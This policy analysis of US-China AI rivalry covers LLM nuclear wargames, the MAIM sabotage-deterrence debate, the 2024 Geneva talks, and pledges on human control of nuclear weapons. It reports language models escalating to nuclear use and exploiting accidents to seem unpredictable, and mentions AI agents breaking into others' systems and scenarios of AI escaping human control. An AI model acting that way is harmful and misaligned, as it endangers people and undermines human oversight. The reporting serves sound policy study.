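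The most recent of these experiments, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises lasting 329 turns in all. Each model played the leader of one of two nuclear powers. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

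In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
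|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages come from few games. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two, so the 7% for Gemini is a single case. That was the only time a model deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because Payne had programmed occasional accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

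Two of Payne's findings are relevant to the collision off Kaohsiung. When an accident happened, only the side that suffered it knew it was an accident, and the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate act. Some models then tried to take advantage of the confusion. One reasoned that its accident had made it look unpredictable, which might be useful. A commander who asked such a model for advice after a collision might be told how to exploit the accident when explaining it would be safer.

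Deadlines mattered even more. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A blockade would create deadlines, since Taiwan keeps only about 11 days' supply of natural gas. If an officer mentioned that figure while asking for options, the model's advice could become more aggressive than it had been in peacetime tests. However, Payne used different stories for the games with and without deadlines, which may explain part of the difference.

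Payne's set-up encouraged escalation in other ways. One side's leader liked taking risks, some instructions warned that an opportunity might never come again, and every game produced a winner. A model may treat such a game as a contest to win, much as a person might play a board game about nuclear war more recklessly than a president would fight a real one. Newer models released since then may also behave differently.

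Games like these can show how a particular model responds to particular instructions, and researchers can afford to repeat them often enough to find unexpected habits. They cannot show what a real commander would do, because the models had no staff to object and no allies or relatives to lose. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. None of the three studies that cast models as leaders tested the most likely arrangement, in which a tired officer has to decide whether to follow a model's advice. An experiment that gave officers occasional bad advice during a mock blockade would reveal more about the danger than more games between models.

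### Chinese worries about losing control

Chinese military writers have worried about the speed of AI for years. Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College described a coming battlefield "singularity", when fighting becomes too fast for the human brain and commanders have to hand much of the decision-making to machines. CNAS (2021), a Washington institute, noted that some American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". The institute warned that people might then lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war.

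More recent Chinese writing suggests that the concern has lasted. Sam Bresnick of CSET, who reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI, reported in 2024 that many of the writers expected it to increase the risk of escalation and doubted that the PLA's data and systems were reliable enough. In 2025 the PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, argued that AI should assist commanders without replacing them, and warned that humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. A Chinese commentary on the website China-US Focus called for talks with Washington to prevent "technological and operational loss of control".

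Some of this writing may be meant for foreign readers, since Beijing benefits from looking responsible while it builds the same weapons. But the technical complaints are harder to explain that way, because an army gains little by publicizing that its systems are unreliable. They probably reflect real doubts among people who know the programs. Those doubts have not slowed the PLA's purchases, perhaps for the reason Chen gave. He thought handing decisions to machines would be unavoidable, since an army that kept people in charge of every decision would be too slow against one that did not.

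## The proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Some American strategists worry more about a future AI that could invent far better weapons than about the weapons the two militaries are buying now. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The paper argues that the United States and China would each sabotage the other's attempt to build it, and that expecting sabotage could keep both from rushing. It calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

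### The argument

If only one country had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons quickly, perhaps including some that would neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that no rival could rely on a promise to use the AI peacefully. A threatened government would therefore act before the project was finished.

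According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the danger would come mainly from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. A lab that started one even a few months before its rivals might pull far ahead.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, sets out the responses the proposal foresees. Together with the spying that comes first, they form a ladder:

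1. spying on the rival's labs
2. covert sabotage that spoils the training of a model
3. open cyberattacks on AI projects
4. physical attacks on data centers
5. wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next. To make the arrangement more stable, the proposal asks governments to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, build data centers far from cities, accept inspections and avoid heavily fortifying their AI projects.

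MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction because a state threatens to attack before its rival has used anything, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

### When a state would strike

A simple inequality captures the choice. A government strikes if

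**p × L × s > C**

where *p* is the probability that the rival's project succeeds, *L* is the loss this would bring, *s* is the chance that sabotage works, and *C* is the expected cost of retaliation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gives its rival a 30% chance of success, expects to lose 100 units if the rival succeeds, and thinks sabotage would work half the time. The expected benefit of striking is 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 = 15. If there is a 20% chance of retaliation that would cause a loss of 60 units, the expected loss from striking is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The government strikes because the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss.

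| Invented case | Benefit of striking | Expected cost | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| Rival's chance of success is 20%, not 30% | 10 | 12 | No |
| Sabotage works 35% of the time, not 50% | 10.5 | 12 | No |
| Chance of retaliation is 30%, not 20% | 15 | 18 | No |
| Chance of retaliation is 30%, but the loss is 150 | 22.5 | 18 | Yes |

Two intelligence analysts who put the rival's chances at 20% and 30% would thus give opposite advice, although nobody could estimate those chances that precisely. The rival faces the same difficulty, because it must guess its opponent's estimates of all four numbers.

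The inequality also assumes that successful sabotage removes the whole danger. MIRI thinks it would usually only cause a delay, since developers can restore a saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games on superintelligence that MIRI's author had seen, the two sides often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never halted it. If a successful attack averted only 60% of the loss in the starting example, the benefit would fall from 15 to 9, too little to justify a strike.

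A threat that makes sense to carry out may still fail to deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out in 2025 that a government which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply gives reason to expect some delay, but a government that thinks its survival depends on winning would probably accept the expense. To stop such a government, the threat would have to extend beyond AI projects, and carrying it out would then be much more dangerous.

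Fear of an AI disaster may not stop a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks, with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

**(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π**

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is a cost paid either way. With π at 0.5 and *I* at 10, again invented numbers, raising *D* from 100 to 200 raises the threshold from 120 to 220. More terrible weapons make striking less attractive. In the paper's model of the AI race *D* drops out, because a country that waits does not make a disaster any less likely. Its rival may cause one anyway.

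*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is less pessimistic. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and the costs of a race can exceed the value of winning. When the costs are high enough, pausing is in a state's own interest. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether one country's restraint lowers the danger, which it does more reliably if the other country also holds back.

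### Red lines and what outsiders can see

AI improves gradually, so its progress is harder to recognize as a threat than a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without people is a recognizable red line. They also say that vague red lines can still deter. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and no one has taken down the grid.

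The grid example is weaker than it looks because a blackout is sudden and obvious, while fully automated research would grow out of work the labs already do. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that by most accounts the leading labs have already begun to automate coding, the part of the research that most people expected to be automated first. It would be hard to identify the day on which such a lab fully automated its research.

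Deterrence would also require rivals to detect a bid for superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments can track chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to superintelligence. Satellite images can show how much cooling a site like Horinger has, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or design a new model.

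Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their doctrine, and that governments can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government must be able to see violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them, but it could see them only after using the threat to obtain inspections. Spying could partly solve this problem. American labs' security is poor enough that China may already know a lot about their work, but Washington would probably find it harder to learn what Chinese labs are doing.

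MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, which are far easier to observe. But a threat would then cover a great deal of ordinary AI work, so it would make more sense as part of an agreement on verified limits than as a warning from one side.

### Dispersed computing

The proposal depends on data centers being large and exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Colossus 2 is one such data center.

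Wildeford and Delaney reply that a developer could rebuild a destroyed site, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many places. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), goes further, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. For now, the case for MAIM seems right about a single training run, which a rival could probably disrupt. Mazarr's point applies to a whole national AI industry, which a government that feared superintelligence enough to attack would want to stop.

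Better security at AI labs could make matters worse. If labs learned to resist spying and cyberattacks, only missiles would be left as a threat, and a worried government would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data center. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers this dangerously unstable, even though it favors deterrence over racing. It argues that mutual deterrence has the advantage of slowing both countries, whereas a race speeds both up.

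### Does the doctrine invite a first strike?

The RAND critics' most serious charge is that the doctrine would make both sides watch each other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's scenario, each government reasons that the other will attack if it thinks a breakthrough is close, so attacking first is safest, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

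Retaliation could be severe. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A data center that serves a research lab may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow AI research could look like the start of a war and lead to inadvertent escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from building superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had named it, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make rash attacks less likely. They are right that the temptation would exist anyway, but a public doctrine also makes sabotage look legitimate and gives military planners a reason to prepare attacks in peacetime. The other side can see these preparations even when it cannot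 tell where the red lines are.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favor making the AI industry more resilient over racing or holding back progress. In the inequality, protection lowers *s*, the chance that sabotage works, so a rival has less reason to strike. But it also removes the restraint that Hendrycks and his colleagues wanted, since a lab that nobody can sabotage can go as fast as it likes. Which approach is better depends largely on whether one fears war or uncontrolled AI more.

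*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney observes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025) that attacks on American data centers would seem much less outlandish once the United States and China were already fighting over the island.

Delaney also roughly estimated the odds that the whole argument holds, with China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one analyst's guesses. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 25%.

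### Would a lead be decisive?

The argument depends mostly on the first of Delaney's steps, because nobody would risk a war to prevent a small disadvantage. China's average lag of about seven months matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, seven months would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

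According to ChinaTalk, Altman is aiming for an AI that can build its own successor by 2028, and frontier researchers broadly agree that AI agents will take over much of AI research. Some doubt that agents can easily take on the messier parts, such as managing projects. ChinaTalk judges that China is not close to such automation. Even if China achieved it, a shortage of compute would limit how many automated researchers it could run.

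So far, though, leads have not compounded. If a leading American lab does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, the gap should widen by almost 11 months every year. But it has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023, probably because following is easier than leading and because Chinese labs can learn from American models. They can distill only the models they have access to, so an American lab that kept its best system for its own research would be much harder to follow, unless someone stole the system. Wildeford and Delaney think China very likely could steal one, which would shrink the lead without sabotage.

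Even a lead of several years might not give one country control over the other. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other despite AI. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the defender's weapons at once, with no chance to rehearse, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Mazarr adds that superintelligence would arrive unevenly, and that discoveries take years to test and manufacture.

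Fearon's case is convincing for the first years of very capable AI, the period a sabotage doctrine would have to cover. An economic lead could still be enormous. Leaders will also act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. If China's leaders thought an American lab was about to make their missiles useless, they might attack even if the lab could not do this.

The belief that a country can gain a decisive lead in AI is widespread in Washington. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that American strategy rests on the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, and considers this idea incomplete. Official statements have recently become more cautious. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Trump said on November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that the two had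 agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Beijing's published plans focus on using AI widely. VandeHei reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) that the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times and that the government wants AI in 90% of the economy by 2030. The Chinese academic Gong Ke said in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the government's main plan for spreading AI never mentions AGI, but that officials understand its importance. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds that Chinese companies also talk less about AGI than American ones, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

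The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees, arguing that the Party does not have to choose between pursuing AGI and putting AI to wide use, because the state builds computing centers and funds research while companies such as Alibaba are expected to deliver the breakthroughs. It cites Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who has called superintelligence the ultimate goal, though his statement is better evidence of Alibaba's aims than of the Party's. Chinese labs are interested in the method that worries Hendrycks. According to jacquesthibs, Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to expect human-level AI but nothing far beyond it.

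The evidence fits a government that is putting wide use of AI first while keeping open the option to race. That order makes sense when chips are scarce, so Beijing's priorities might change if it had more of them. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing Americans argue that the United States cannot slow down because China won't. They have less reason to argue this if China is not racing now.

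MAIM in its present form would also be weaker if China did not expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power. China would then have little reason to risk a war over it, so American labs would have little sabotage to fear. Mazarr says most reports find no sign that Chinese experts see a decisive disadvantage approaching.

That could change quickly. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China scholar Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, however, and may not signal a change of policy. If Chinese leaders came to share that fear while an American lab was already automating its research, they would have to decide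 how to respond without having told Washington what they would not accept.

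## The Geneva talks of May 2024

Before 2026, American and Chinese officials held only one formal meeting to discuss their fears about AI. They talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on May 14, 2024, and agreed on very little. Their governments did not arrange new talks until Trump and Xi met in Beijing two years later.

### From Woodside to Geneva

At Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They did not reach the concrete agreement on AI that had been rumored. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the commitment to talks a "modest deliverable" and pointed out that their form and content were still unclear.

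The two governments described the promise to hold talks differently from the start. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) presents the talks as a way to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists them among several areas of cooperation and does not mention risk. According to the Chinese readout, Xi complained at Woodside that American export controls were meant to contain China.

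Arranging the meeting took six months. In January 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, discussed holding it in the spring, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024). In late April, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) still reported little progress in defining the talks. That month, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing to hold them, as Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

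### Who came and what they wanted

Each side sent roughly nine officials, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. The Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces.

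Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI and were not seeking a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'*. They ruled out joint research and said that American controls on technology were "not up for negotiation." Washington had been urging China to promise that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons, but the officials would not say whether this was a priority for Geneva. One official said that China's use of AI in its military and security services often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and that the talks were a chance to tell Beijing this directly.

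China wanted the United States to lift its chip controls, but the Americans had said before the meeting that they would not discuss them. China also wanted the United Nations to lead in writing international rules for AI. Camp and Bachman think Beijing probably prefers the UN because it does not want the United States to control global safety standards alone.

### The two readouts

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting. The American one is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and Geopolitechs translated the Chinese one. Both governments called the discussion constructive and acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as benefits, but their accounts differ on most of the details.

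| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the other side | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A widely accepted framework and standards, with the UN in the lead |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in richer and poorer countries | Economic and social development |
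| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed near San Francisco |

The American statement gave no example of misuse, so Beijing could treat the charge as a general accusation. China's complaint was more specific, since everyone knew which restrictions it meant. Neither government announced a date for another meeting.

The two governments were closer at the UN than these statements suggest. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. It called for safe and trustworthy AI that would help countries develop, and China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, according to Camp and Bachman. American officials said they had negotiated "very hard" with China over the text. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries in the use of AI, and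 China's ambassador publicly thanked Washington for its help. Neither resolution is binding and both leave out military uses, so supporting them required little of either government. But they show that American and Chinese diplomats could agree on a text about AI when chips were not involved.

### Why no second round followed

Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, saying that each side arrived with its own expectations about the agenda and likely results.

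Others blame the choice of delegates. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) gives much the same account. However, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the participants as generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council, and says technical expertise was "sorely lacking."

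Neither account fully matches the published lists. Chhabra and Center were policy officials, and Center is a historian by training. China's delegation included the internet regulator, which vets chatbots, as well as diplomats. But the governments named only the leaders and the agencies, so the other delegates may have included specialists. McGuire was well placed to know who they were, though he uses the story to argue for tighter chip controls.

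Sending more engineers would probably not have settled the argument over chips. Xi had complained about the export controls in person at Woodside, so any Chinese delegation would have raised them. The disagreement over the agenda therefore explains the poor meeting better than the choice of delegates does, but it doesn't explain why there was only one meeting.

Beijing was still willing to continue the talks that summer. Sullivan and Wang met again in August 2024 and agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time," according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House mentioned only "next steps" on AI safety and risk in its readout. In November, Biden and Xi declared in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a result that *China-US launch AI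 dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces to the Geneva talks. If that is right, those talks were less of a failure than their critics say.

The first meeting had taken six months to arrange. At that pace, a second one agreed in late August would have taken place in late February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The American election is therefore probably the main reason his officials never held another round.

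The election does not explain why the Trump administration waited until May 2026 to agree to new talks. The fight over tariffs and rare earths in 2025 must have caused some of the delay. The Asia Society adds that no American agency had both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. Center's post at the State Department did not survive the change of government, and no other office had a strong reason to take over the talks. This seems to explain well how the channel lapsed in Washington, but it explains China's side less well, since China had no change of government.

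### Lessons for later talks

In the Brookings article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude from the Geneva talks that each government should send technical experts along with senior officials. They want the two sides to regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either having to make concessions. They would keep export controls, China's open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

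Part of MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the Geneva talks is doubtful. They write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, as does Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. But the American officials who briefed reporters presented the meeting as part of civilian work on AI safety. The claim has some basis, since The Japan Times reports that both sides stressed their wish to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the American team as technical experts, which the Asia Society disputes.

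Their advice about expertise is sound even if they are wrong about who was in Geneva. Professional model testers from the two countries can compare how they look for dangerous abilities before their governments resolve their disputes. Keeping chips off the agenda is harder. American officials tried in 2024, but the Chinese delegation raised the chip controls anyway.

Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests leaving export controls to the economic talks that already deal with them. Beijing would have little reason to accept this unless it could gain something in those talks. The Biden administration held consultations on enforcing export controls, but used them to explain its rules rather than negotiate. Keeping export controls out of the AI talks may be more realistic now that the trade truce has made some controls negotiable, including the suspended affiliates rule.

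McGuire agrees that a dialogue should leave out export controls, but he wants Washington to tighten them at the same time. He argues that Beijing will negotiate seriously about safety only when it is too far behind to hope to catch up, but one bad meeting is weak evidence for this. Tighter controls would also give Chinese officials more to complain about, at least until the American lead became as large as McGuire hopes.

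### What the unofficial talks produced

Unofficial talks had begun years before Geneva and continued after the official ones stopped. Around the time of the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese experts with close government ties also met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes that meeting as a well-planned and deeper exchange. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight unofficial US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024, only two of them specifically about frontier model safety. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military. In June 2024, a Center for Data Innovation article argued that the official dialogue should include scientists and people from AI companies, partly because they would make it less political.

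Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held meetings on AI in national security since 2019. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, says officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies. An unofficial group can do that work, and governments can disown the results. Hass says some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then a later one suddenly makes progress.

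The group has published a glossary of AI terms in installments, which is useful because the two sides can understand the same term differently. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security." An American who proposes talks on AI safety may mean keeping models under human control, while a Chinese official may take it to mean protecting the state from foreign technology. Negotiators could agree on a sentence containing that word and later find that they had promised different things.

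Tech Policy Press credits the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings with helping to lay the groundwork for Geneva. If they did, much of that preparation did not reach the officials who set the agenda, since Hass himself thinks those officials arrived unprepared. The case that the meetings influenced officials is stronger for 2026. Brookings published a report that year on the risks of AI in the hands of terrorists and other nonstate actors, and after the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said that the two countries would work on keeping advanced models away from such groups. But in April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that found previously unknown software flaws, and that announcement alone could have led officials to take up the subject.

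The International Dialogues on AI Safety rely more on scientists. Two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and two Chinese ones, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. The participants called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

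- copy or improve itself without human approval
- seek undue power
- give substantial help to someone building weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things

The group met in Venice that September and asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on how to verify safety claims. It met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for stronger efforts to keep advanced AI under human control.

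These statements are much more specific than anything that came out of Geneva, partly because the scientists were not committing their governments to anything. It is hard to show that the statements changed policy. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), promised at a summit in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable. The promise resembles the scientists' list, but the British and South Korean governments had organized the pledge, and some American labs were already setting such limits. The list also did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into other organizations' systems on their own in 2026, which comes close to the kind of cyberattack that the scientists wanted to rule out.

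A small survey by Kimmel, a former American diplomat, suggests why such ideas rarely become policy. He asked seven former officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks, to rate 12 possible topics for a dialogue on AI safety. Both groups thought most of the topics were valuable. But the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of leading to a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The people from the unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

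Kimmel found most of these 13 people through his own contacts, so the result is only suggestive. Still, the former officials had reason for caution, because talks with China often fail over unrelated issues. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change.

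## Statements on human control of nuclear weapons and military force

The former officials in Kimmel's survey thought nuclear risk was one of the few topics that could support a productive dialogue on AI. American and Chinese leaders also made their first specific joint promise about AI on this subject, in Lima in November 2024. Two years later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen about AI in military decisions. Both commitments are political, so breaking them would not violate a treaty.

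### How the Lima statement came about

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." The Chinese summary of the meeting also included the statement on nuclear weapons, so neither government has disputed that Xi made it.

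Sullivan told reporters that the agreement was an important first step for two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk. China had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

The United States had been seeking a Chinese commitment to human control of nuclear weapons for some time. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The prospects then seemed to worsen. In July China suspended arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and in September it declined to endorse a document containing the nuclear pledge at a summit in Seoul.

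Neither government has said much about why Xi agreed two months later, but the wording and origin of the Lima statement suggest possible reasons. It committed China to less than the 2022 pledge would have, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the steps before and after it. It also included a phrase China favored, as Chinese papers on military AI had been calling for a "prudent and responsible" attitude for several years. And it was a promise between two presidents, unlike the Seoul document, which came from a process that American allies had organized.

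Xi also gave up very little by making the promise. The Communist Party keeps China's nuclear weapons under the tight control of the Central Military Commission, and there is no public sign that it has ever considered letting a computer decide to use them.

### Which parts of the nuclear chain it covers

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes late in a chain of events. Suppose an American satellite detects the heat of several rockets rising from a Chinese missile field. Software compares the signal with radar data and issues a warning. Officers, perhaps with help from other software, explain the options to the president. If the president orders a strike, crews receive the order in code and launch the missiles. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from one country to the other, and detection and consultation use up much of that, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

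| Link | What AI could do | Lima statement | American pledge of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Tell a rocket's heat from sunlight or a fire | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision |
| Warning | Judge whether an attack is under way | Not covered | Covered |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses | Not covered | Covered |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered |
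| Launch | Send the order and fire the missiles | Unclear | Covered |

"Covered" means that a person must stay in control or involved. Neither text bans AI from any link.

The gaps matter because both militaries are more likely to use AI for warning and advice than to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, said a few weeks before the Lima statement that AI would help leaders decide but must never make the decision for them. His position is consistent with the statement, but so is a case in which a program warns the president that an attack is almost certainly under way and ranks retaliation as the first option, when he has six minutes to choose. The president would still control the decision, but the program would have shaped nearly everything he knew about the attack.

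Petrov, who judged the 1983 missile alarm to be false, worked in early warning. A country could replace every officer in that role with software and still keep the Lima promise, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Missile warning systems are becoming more important in China. Beijing promises never to use nuclear weapons first and has traditionally stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, which would give its leaders time to check a report of an attack. But the Pentagon believes China is building the ability to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles. A false warning would then be more dangerous than it was when China planned to absorb an attack before responding.

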